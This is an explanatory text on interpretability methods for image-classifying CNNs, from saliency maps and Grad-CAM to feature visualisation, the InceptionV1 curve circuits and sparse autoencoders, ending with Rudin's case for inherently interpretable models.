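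Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a network gives "car" a score of 10 if at least one of two wheels is in view, and 0 otherwise. Covering either wheel alone leaves the score at 10, so neither appears to matter. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, solves this by adding the parts of the image in every possible order and averaging what each part adds to the score. Whichever wheel comes first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5. But ten parts have more than 3.6 million orders, so in practice software tries only a random sample.

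### Taking the gradient of the class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, found a much cheaper way to make a map. They started from a linear model, in which the score for a class is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. The image $I$ is a long list of pixel values, and the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A CNN is far from linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear model in the immediate neighbourhood of a particular image $I_0$:

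$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^T (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Backpropagation computes $w$ in a single pass. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed, and it works out how the class score would change with each pixel. (The same derivative can guide the synthesis of an image that represents a whole class, but a saliency map concerns one photograph.) A colour image has three derivatives at each pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest, ignoring its sign:

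$$M_{ij} = \max_{q \in \{R,G,B\}} |w_{ijq}|$$

If the derivatives at some pixel are 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, the map shows 0.5. Raising the green value by 2 would lower the class score by about 1. The map drops the sign, so a bright point could mark a pixel where brightening would raise the class score or lower it.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to an image, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing part of it. Suppose a score equals the brightness of one patch, capped at 1, and the patch has a brightness of 2. Making the patch slightly darker leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero and the patch is missing from the saliency map. Painting it black lowers the score to 0, so occlusion with a black square marks the patch as decisive. Both maps are correct, but they measure different things. A doctor who asks whether a shadow on a scan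 led to a diagnosis probably wants to know whether the diagnosis would change without the shadow.

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to find objects. In ImageNet's localisation contest, a program had to name the object correctly and draw an accurate box around it. A map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's head, so they used colour to find the rest. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as samples of the background. A segmentation program then extended the object to other pixels of similar colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece.

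This method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner of the 2013 contest. The winner had trained on images with boxes drawn on them, whereas Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on labels. The method also did better than their entry from the year before, which had used boxes and had an error of 50.0%. Some of the remaining error did not come from the maps, since the network's five guesses left out the correct label for 17.7% of validation images. However, some of the boxes' accuracy came from the segmentation program.

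This kind of test measures whether a map highlights the object, but a network doesn't always rely on the object. If a network recognised sheep by the grass around them, an accurate map would highlight the grass and fail the test.

### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet and the gradient map use almost identical calculations, though they seem to come from different ideas. Both methods go back through a convolution by applying the flipped filters, and through max pooling by returning the value to the position of the maximum. They differ only in how they go back through the ReLU.

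Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced a third rule in *Striving for Simplicity*. Their CNN had no max pooling, so the deconvnet had no switches to use, and it failed to produce recognisable pictures from the higher layers. They therefore combined the other two rules into a method they named guided backpropagation. The table traces four units through one ReLU layer.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
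|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU on the way up | 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Signal from above on the way down | −2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient passes on | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes on | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient rule passes a signal on only if the unit's input was positive. Unit A was active, so the gradient keeps its −2, which is evidence against the class because more activity there would lower the score. Units B and D were off, so a small change in their inputs would not have affected anything above them.

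The deconvnet passes on every positive signal, regardless of the input. It drops unit A's evidence against the class and passes on a signal of 3 through unit B, even though that unit was off. Guided backpropagation requires both the input and the signal to be positive, so only unit C's signal remains.

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that neither rule gives the true derivative of the score, but they preferred guided backpropagation because its pictures were sharper. To compare the methods fairly, they added max pooling to their trained network so that the deconvnet would have its switches, and guided backpropagation still produced better-looking pictures. They got the same result with a network that had used max pooling throughout its training.

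They judged the pictures by eye, however, and a picture can be sharp because it copies the photograph. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet partly recover the input image, while the plain gradient does not. This would explain why, in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture for the cat as for the dog in a photograph of both.

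### Maps from the last convolutional layer

Class activation mapping (CAM) does distinguish between classes, because it stops at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing down to the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, removed the fully connected layers from several well-known CNNs, since those layers mix together information from all parts of the image. In their place they put global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average. The class score is then a weighted sum of these averages, and changing the order of the sums gives the contribution of each position:

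$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

Here $M_c$ is the class activation map, $A_{ij}^k$ is the response of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $w_k^c$ is the weight of that feature map for class $c$, and $Z$ is the number of positions.

An example network has two feature maps, each with four positions. Map 1 has a weight of 1 for "cat" and −0.25 for "dog". Map 2 has −0.5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog".

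| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | CAM for "cat" | CAM for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The averages in the last two columns are the class scores. The top left counts toward "cat" and against "dog", and the bottom right does the reverse. Zhou and colleagues found a similar contrast in a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

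CAM explains this final step exactly, whereas the gradient map relies on an approximation. But CAM does not explain anything below the last convolutional layer. In the example, it shows that map 1 supplied the evidence for "cat", but not whether map 1 responds to ears, fur or a cushion that cats often sit on.

CAM also loses much of the detail in an image. The last feature maps in the networks that Zhou and colleagues adapted had 13×13 or 14×14 positions. In a 14×14 map of a 224×224 image, each position corresponds to a square of 16×16 pixels. Software enlarges the map to the size of the photograph and smooths it, which makes it look more precise than it is. The value at each position also depends on an area much larger than its square, so a bright spot shows only roughly where the evidence was.

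A finer grid helped locate objects but could make classification worse. The original GoogLeNet, a CNN from 2014, ends with a 7×7 grid. Zhou and colleagues removed some of its upper layers to get a 14×14 grid, then added a new convolutional layer and trained the network further. Top-5 localisation error on validation images fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, while top-5 classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%.

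Selvaraju and colleagues wanted similar maps without having to change or retrain the network. Their method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM), keeps the fully connected layers and uses backpropagation to estimate how much each feature map matters:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

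The first formula averages the gradient over all positions of map $k$ to get a single weight. The second adds up the weighted maps and applies a ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero. In a network with the structure CAM requires, the weights are the same as CAM's apart from a constant factor. Grad-CAM would therefore mark the top left for "cat" in the example above, but the −2 at the bottom right would become zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because without it the maps sometimes covered more than the class. Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a separate map of the regions that count against the class.

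They compared the methods on VGG-16, a CNN with 16 layers of weights, using validation images from ImageNet:

| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-5 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 61.1% | 51.5% | 10.9% |
| CAM | 57.2% | 45.1% | 12.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 46.4% | 10.9% |

Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM without changing the network's accuracy. Both methods located objects better than the finer gradient maps did, so a more detailed map does not necessarily locate an object better.

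Averaging the gradient can also lose information. Suppose a feature map has a response of 4 on both sides of an image, and the gradient is +1 on the left and −1 on the right. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the map zero weight. A later variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each response by the gradient at the same location, which would give 4 on the left and −4 on the right.

To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the coarse Grad-CAM map and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the picture from guided backpropagation. For the class "tiger cat", the resulting Guided Grad-CAM picture shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog beside it. They asked 43 online workers which of two kinds of object each picture explained. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone, which is no better than the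 50% expected from guessing. The Grad-CAM map selects the region, but the detail within it still comes from guided backpropagation and has the same weaknesses.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to correct a network, much as Zeiler and Fergus had hoped to do with their pictures. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on 250 photographs of each from an image search engine. It did well on other photographs from the search engine, but was right only 82% of the time on a separate test set. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles, and it had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of photographs in each class the same and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose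 to 90%.

Anyone could have found the imbalance by counting the men and women in the photographs, but the maps added evidence that the network was using it. The researchers changed the photographs and not the network's design, so this was also a more direct test of what they had seen than the redesign of the 2012 network.

### Which methods people still use

Software libraries still include nearly all of these methods. Captum, Meta's library of interpretability tools, lists gradient saliency, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and occlusion in its *Algorithm Descriptions*. PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* describes a package with more than a dozen relatives of Grad-CAM. The package also works on transformers once the user arranges the patch responses back into a grid. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches gradient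 saliency, warns that its maps tend to be noisy, and then presents Grad-CAM as a coarser alternative that distinguishes better between classes.

Reviews of published research better show which methods people use, at least in medicine, where Grad-CAM is well ahead. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted 76 uses of explanation methods, 36 of which were Grad-CAM. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies, of which 31 used Grad-CAM and three used other saliency maps. Eighty described no explanation method, and many researchers therefore still publish a classifier on the basis of its test results. Guided backpropagation has stayed in use longer in heart imaging, where *A pipeline for developing deep learning prognostic prediction models* lists it among the most used techniques, along with CAM and a method based on Shapley values.

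In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that Grad-CAM and its variants are also the most common choice for three-dimensional scans. The loss of resolution matters more here, because a coarse map can hide a small lesion even when the network has processed the whole scan. Most of the studies showed the map as flat slices, which makes it hard to judge how far a marked region extends, and few measured the quality of their maps.

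Occlusion is still used where people can wait for it. A team at Masaryk University in Brno had used it to explain a CNN that detects prostate cancer in tissue samples. The network classified every slide in its test set correctly, though the slides came from only ten patients. The team still wanted maps so that pathologists could see whether the network relied on the signs of cancer they look for. Occlusion took about 27 minutes for a slide cut into 1,499 overlapping tiles. Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) tested faster methods in *Beyond Occlusion*, and measured about one minute for CAM and just over two for HiResCAM. They chose HiResCAM, which reduced the time for all 87 slides from 3.3 days to two hours.

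A pathologist examined the maps from the two faster methods, CAM and HiResCAM, and found that both picked out recognised signs of cancer. CAM was more sensitive to densely packed nuclei, while HiResCAM was more sensitive to single chains of nuclei and to enlarged nuclei with a halo, but produced many more false positives. CAM, which has no ReLU to remove negative values, also marked patterns of healthy tissue. The network was the same in every case, so a pathologist's impression of what it relied on would have depended partly on which method the team installed.

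## The case for looking inside: what individual units respond to

Saliency maps don't show what the units inside a network respond to. Zeiler and Fergus tried to find out by collecting the photographs that activated each feature map most strongly. But things that often appear together in photographs are hard to separate this way. If the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show clocks, the unit may respond to clocks, to circles or to any curved line.

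Researchers can instead synthesise an image to raise the unit's response. The process adds only what raises the response, so the image is more direct evidence of what causes it. Some researchers have also used the weights to work out how earlier units produce that response.

### Changing the image instead of the weights

During training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image:

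1. Start with random pixel values.
2. Run the network, then use backpropagation to work out how the response $a$ of the chosen unit would change with each pixel.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the response.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, or until the response stops rising.

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

This is called gradient ascent because each step goes up the slope. It can be expected to find only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, so different starting images may give different results.

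*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) introduces the method through a similar experiment in neuroscience. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel found a cell in a cat's visual cortex that fired when a bar of light had a certain position and orientation. They had to try one stimulus after another, whereas activation maximization uses backpropagation to compute how to change the image so that a unit responds more strongly. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) credits the method to Erhan and colleagues, who in 2009 applied it to two older kinds of neural network trained on handwritten digits.

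Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman then applied it to a CNN trained on ImageNet. In the same paper that introduced their saliency maps, they synthesised an image for a whole class by maximising

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The second term is the sum of the squared pixel values, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A linear model shows why it is necessary. If $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, making the same pattern stronger always raises the score, so the score has no maximum. With the penalty, the best image is $I = w_c / 2\lambda$, which is a picture of the weights. A CNN has no such formula, so Simonyan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They had subtracted the average training image from the network's inputs, so they started from an image of zeros and added the average back at the end.

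They maximised the class score rather than the probability, because the probability can rise without any more evidence for the class. In the earlier softmax example, scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox gave cat a probability of about 84%. If the scores change to 1, −10 and −10, the probability of cat rises above 99.9%, although its score has fallen. An image could therefore get a high probability for cat just by looking unlike a dog or a fox. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, and the images were less clear.

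In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also got better images from scores, but they doubted that this was the full explanation. Softmax may simply make gradient ascent harder.

### Why the images come out as noise

Gradient ascent with no restriction on the image usually produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns that excite the unit very strongly. One reason is that an image contains so many pixels. Suppose it has 150,000 pixel values, and changing each by one brightness level changes the response by 0.001. If the effects add up, changing every value by one level in the right direction raises the response by 150, though nobody would notice the difference.

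Strides and pooling make this worse. A filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once. If its weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large at the pixels it covers twice, so repeated gradient steps create stripes, or a checkerboard in two dimensions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought this was an important part of the explanation but did not claim to understand the noise fully.

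Most progress since 2009 has come from restricting the image. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi added a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, called total variation. The differences add up to 27 in the row 0, 9, 0, 9 but only 9 in the row 0, 0, 9, 9, so the penalty is three times as large for stripes as for a single edge. Nguyen and colleagues instead blurred the image at each step, which removes fine patterns before they can build up. Yosinski and colleagues also used blurring, among other restrictions, and produced images for units in every layer of a CNN. Both the penalty and blurring weaken real edges along with the noise.

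Jitter, which Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced at Google in the same year, shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. This suppresses noise because noise depends on exact alignment. A filter with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) gives a response of 4 on an image with matching stripes, but shifting the image by one pixel makes the response −4, so the responses cancel over many shifts. A filter with weights (−1, −1, 1, 1) also gives 4 on a matching edge, but a one-pixel shift only lowers this to 2, so the edge survives the jitter.

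Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also changed how they represented the image. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. In photographs, the broad waves have far more energy than the fine ones. The researchers applied gradient ascent to the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, and rescaled them so that each step changed the broad waves more. They also separated the colours, which tend to vary together in photographs. These changes leave the maxima the same but affect which one gradient ascent approaches and how quickly. The researchers could not tell which of these two effects improved the images. They ran the method for 2,560 steps, combined with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

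Another option is to search only among images from a second network trained to generate realistic pictures. The results are the most photographic, but it is hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) still describe a conflict between images that people can recognise and images that strongly activate the feature in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*.

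Zhu and Cangelosi used the wave method with random transformations on three CNNs and a transformer. The images for "ladybug" had red and black spots in all four networks. Images from MobileNet, the smallest CNN, tended to repeat the same small motif, while the transformer's were more diffuse. MobileNet's images showed edges and fine textures in the early layers, honeycombs and spirals in the middle layers, and fur and eyes near the top. This matches the progression Zeiler and Fergus found with photographs.

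### Several images for one unit

A single image can still give the wrong impression of what a unit responds to. For one unit, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got an image that resembled the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. They then synthesised several images together, adding a reward for differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed that the unit responded to fur texture, and it even responded to a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

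The reward for being different is called a diversity term:

$$D = -\sum_{a \neq b} \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{|v_a| \, |v_b|}$$

For each image $a$, the list $v_a$ records how strongly each pair of feature maps responds in the same places. The fraction measures how similar two lists are, regardless of their overall size. Because of the minus sign, images score higher when their combinations of textures differ. But this can introduce things that the unit doesn't respond to, such as stray eyes, so someone still has to check photographs.

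### Inverting a layer, and DeepDream

Researchers can use the same procedure to find out what a whole layer preserves. Mahendran and Vedaldi took the responses $\Phi(x_0)$ of one layer to a photograph $x_0$ and searched for an image that would produce the same responses:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images, such as total variation. If the result shows the right object in the wrong place, the layer has kept information about the object and lost some about its position. For example, the edge filter described earlier gives a pooled value of 12 wherever the edge is, so the search could put it in any of those places. The penalty fills in what the layer lost, so a natural-looking detail may come from the penalty rather than the layer.

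DeepDream, which made this kind of image famous in 2015, maximises the sum of the squared responses of a whole layer. The derivative of $a^2$ is $2a$, so a response of 10 gets ten times as much weight as a response of 1. If the starting image is a photograph of clouds and some units respond faintly to a patch that looks like a dog, each step makes the patch more like a dog. The result shows what the layer can respond to but reveals little about how the network classifies the clouds.

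### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Someone has to look at each of these images and decide what it shows. In 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced that judgement with a measurement called Network Dissection. They assembled Broden, a dataset in which people had labelled the pixels of each image with concepts of six kinds: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the region $M$ where it responded strongly and compared this with the region $L$ that people had labelled with a concept:

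$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a unit responds strongly across 100 pixels, a dog covers 80, and 60 pixels are in both regions, the IoU is those 60 pixels divided by the 120 in either region, or 0.5. The unit gets the label with the highest IoU.

The score allows whole networks to be compared, but the best label can only be one that Broden contains. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that Network Dissection matched to cats but that seemed to respond to whiskers pointing left. Network Dissection also weakly matched apparent curve detectors to objects that such an early layer could hardly recognise. A high score may also reflect things that occur together, as with the photographs of clocks.

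### How a network detects a curve

Knowing what a unit responds to does not explain how the network produces the response. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares working that out to reverse engineering a computer program from its compiled instructions, with the weights as the instructions. A third-layer filter is unreadable to someone who doesn't know what its inputs mean. Once researchers know that one input responds to vertical edges and another to horizontal ones, the weights on those inputs start to make sense.

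In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. They called a group of features and the weights between them a circuit. They claimed that people can understand the features, that people can understand the circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They described all three claims as speculative.

Their main example was a family of ten units in the network's fifth layer, counting each branching block as one layer. Each unit responds to curves in a particular orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. The second layer contains edge detectors that tolerate small shifts in position. The third combines edges into lines and tiny curves. The fourth contains simpler curve detectors, which, together with line detectors, supply most of the input to the ten units.

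The weights between an early curve detector and a later one form a 5×5 grid. If the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc, and the weights around them are close to zero or slightly negative. The later unit therefore responds most when short curves line up along a longer one. If the orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative.

A simplified version has three positions along the arc, with weights of 1 for short curves that bend the right way and −1 for short curves that bend the opposite way. If the early detectors respond with 2 at each position, the total is 6 for a matching curve and −6 for an opposite one. ReLU turns the −6 into 0. In the real network, these grids combine the weights of two successive convolutions, and this calculation leaves out one ReLU between them.

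### Testing the account of curves

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested this account in *Curve Detectors*. Activation maximisation produced curves every time, even with a diversity term. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one unit, its response faded and the unit for the next orientation responded instead. They also drew artificial curves, some of which produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet images. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners.

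For one unit, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. Nearly all of the strongest responses came from images with curves. But strong responses are rare. Most images that activate the unit do so only weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of them.

The researchers judged how much this matters by considering both the size and the frequency of the responses. For example, 90 images with a response of 1 contribute as much to the total as 3 images with a response of 30. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the unit's output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and a closer analysis found faint curves that Cammarata had missed in many of these images. Their explanation is plausible, but the unit could still have some other minor role in the remaining 45%.

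The weights also supported the account. Units in the next layer combine the curve detectors' outputs to detect circles and spirals, as one would expect. In the most demanding test, described in *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues followed their explanation to set the weights of a small network by hand. Its artificial curve detectors responded much like the originals across a range of orientations and radii, which probably wouldn't have happened if their explanation of the main mechanism were wrong. The original may still contain other mechanisms. The handmade version did less well with varied colours and textures, and many of the original's smaller weights remain unexplained.

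The tests also showed that tiny changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change a unit's response dramatically, which is a weakness in the network itself. Someone who knows what a unit generally responds to may therefore still fail to predict its response to a particular image.

Some units respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, a pattern nobody on the team had expected. These units help the network find the boundary of an object in front of a blurred background. In one circuit, separate pathways process dogs' heads facing left and right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and a later unit responds to heads facing either way.

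### Units that respond to unrelated things

A unit in the tenth layer of InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Activation maximisation with a diversity term produces whiskers in some images and shiny bodywork in others, so the unit does not seem to respond to a feature that cats and cars share. Such units, which researchers call polysemantic, make circuits much harder to read, because if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them has to represent 25 possible connections.

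Olah and colleagues found a unit in the network's eighth layer that responds to wheels below windows and seems to detect only cars. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several units that mostly respond to dogs.

The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. In a space with $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The next example fits three features into two units.

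| In the photograph | Unit A | Unit B | Dog: ReLU(A − B) | Cat: ReLU(B − A) | Car: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit A responds to dogs and cars, and unit B to cats and cars, so neither can be interpreted alone. The next layer can still distinguish all three features as long as only one is present, but a photograph of a dog with a cat produces the same responses as a photograph of a car. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and most photographs contain few of the many things a network can recognise.

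The hypothesis remains disputed, although Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues cite recent evidence for it in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). In 2026 Cammarata argued that training may instead extend one concept into related ones, so that meanings which look unrelated have a common origin. Cammarata's example came from text, and it is hard to see what common origin whiskers and bodywork would have.

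If features are combinations of units, single units are the wrong things to visualise, but they are not arbitrary. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random combinations of units often seemed meaningful, though less often than single units did.

### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover the separate features. Its input $x$ is the list of responses of all the units in one layer at one position in an image. An encoder turns this into a longer list of feature values $f_i$, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the original responses:

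$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x) \, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, meaning a particular combination of units, and $b$ and $c$ are constants that the autoencoder learns. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the responses. The second, the sparsity penalty, favours explanations that use few features. Without it, a list with more features than units could rebuild the responses in many equally good ways, most of them meaningless.

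In the example with dogs and cats, a car gives responses of (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild these as a dog, (1, 0), plus a cat, (0, 1), at a penalty of $2\lambda$. The vector (1, 1) has a length of about 1.41, so a single feature in that direction would bring a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours a separate feature for cars. But the autoencoder would also use that feature for a photograph of a dog with a cat, since it cannot recover a distinction that the layer has lost.

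In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the first five layers. Cammarata and colleagues had found gaps between the orientations that their ten curve detectors covered, as well as "double curve" units, which respond to two very different orientations and partly fill those gaps. Gorton trained an autoencoder on the part of the fifth layer that contains the curve detectors, giving it eight times as many features as that part has units. Some of its features matched the known detectors, and others responded to curves in the missing orientations.

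The autoencoder split one double curve unit mainly into three features: two single curves and another double curve. Gorton suspected the double curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder. With a stronger sparsity penalty, that feature became weaker and the single curves stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means the result depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton called the work a very early report and relied on examples instead of a systematic count.

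Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued with the sixth to tenth layers. This type of autoencoder keeps the 32 largest feature values and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of adjusting a sparsity penalty. InceptionV1 splits each of these layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. In the seventh and eighth layers, Bozoukov found that many features concentrated in the 5×5 branch responded to animals in a particular pose or part of the image. In the ninth, colour features depended heavily on a 1×1 branch, which makes sense because a filter needs only one position to measure colour.

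Bozoukov also traced a circuit in which features for animals facing left and right feed into one for animals' faces, which feeds into features for dogs' fur and legs. This extends the circuits work to layers where polysemantic units had obstructed it, but it still rests on selected examples. A good overall score for an autoencoder would not settle whether its features reflect what a network has learned, because researchers have found that such scores can also be good for transformers with random weights.

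### How much of one network people have explained

InceptionV1 is the most closely studied CNN of this kind, but people have explained only a small part of it. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* sorts the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families, such as edges, curves and fur. Olah and colleagues studied some for months but many for only a few minutes. They had low confidence in some families, and some units didn't fit into any. The later layers contain about 4,750 more units. In *Zoom In*, the same team wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model.

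Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying the ten curve detectors, but the work took months. They argued that a quick look at synthesised images and photographs is usually enough to understand a unit's main role. Some of the work may also apply to other networks, since the team found similar curve detectors in three other well-known CNNs. At the time, however, their evidence that features recur across networks was informal and covered only a few simple features.

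Automatic descriptions can cover many more units. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes units mainly in the layer just before the class scores. The method first skips units whose strongest responses barely stand out from their ordinary ones. For each remaining unit, it takes the 20 images with the strongest responses, crops them to the region where the unit responds and groups similar crops. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then chooses descriptions for each group from a list of common words or labelled concepts.

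The researchers then test each description by using an image generator to make new pictures from it and counting how many excite the unit more than 99% of ordinary images do. For one unit, 98% of the pictures generated from "curly dense coat" met this threshold, compared with only 26% of those generated from a description involving small round whiskers. The table gives the average rates for ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers. CLIP-Dissect is an earlier method that also uses CLIP.

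| Source of the descriptions | Generated pictures that strongly excite the unit |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 58% |
| Ji and colleagues, without the final test | 73% |
| Ji and colleagues, with the final test | 86% |

The last figure is inflated because Ji and colleagues discard descriptions with below-average rates and then recalculate the average. This final test accounts for nearly half of the gain over CLIP-Dissect. The 73% figure is a fairer comparison, though it also excludes the units that were hardest for the method to describe. On a network trained on satellite images, which the generator reproduces poorly, the rate after the final test was 75%.

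The test can reject a wrong description, but a description that passes may still be wrong or incomplete. Pictures of a curly dense coat probably contain dogs, so a unit that responds to dogs' faces might also pass with that description. A polysemantic unit can pass with a description of only one of its meanings. Ji and colleagues also switched off a unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mostly for cats and their relatives. This is better evidence that the network uses the unit to recognise cats, but it does not explain how earlier layers detect the eyes.

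## The case for networks designed to be interpretable

Researchers took months to explain ten curve detectors in a network that was not designed to be interpretable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making serious decisions, such as granting parole or diagnosing cancer, should instead build an inherently interpretable model, whose computation serves as the explanation.

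### Why Rudin rejects explanations of black boxes

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong," where an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the explanation agreed with the original on every input, nobody would need the original, so any explanation worth adding must disagree with it somewhere. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and its user usually can't tell which.

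Agreement isn't enough either, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model fitted to the scores can use race even if COMPAS never does.

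Rudin complains that saliency maps leave out too much. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. Researchers usually print only the map for the correct class, so their readers wouldn't see the similarity.

The claim that explanations must be wrong is strongest against models that imitate other models. A class activation map instead shows the last step of the calculation exactly, so it is incomplete but not false. Incomplete explanations can still be useful. Grad-CAM maps, for example, showed that a network was telling doctors from nurses by their faces and hair. But users cannot tell from a map alone whether what it leaves out matters.

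### Evidence from tables and a claim about images

People accept these risks because they expect an interpretable model to be less accurate. Rudin says it is a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. A well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises, but it is not based on data.

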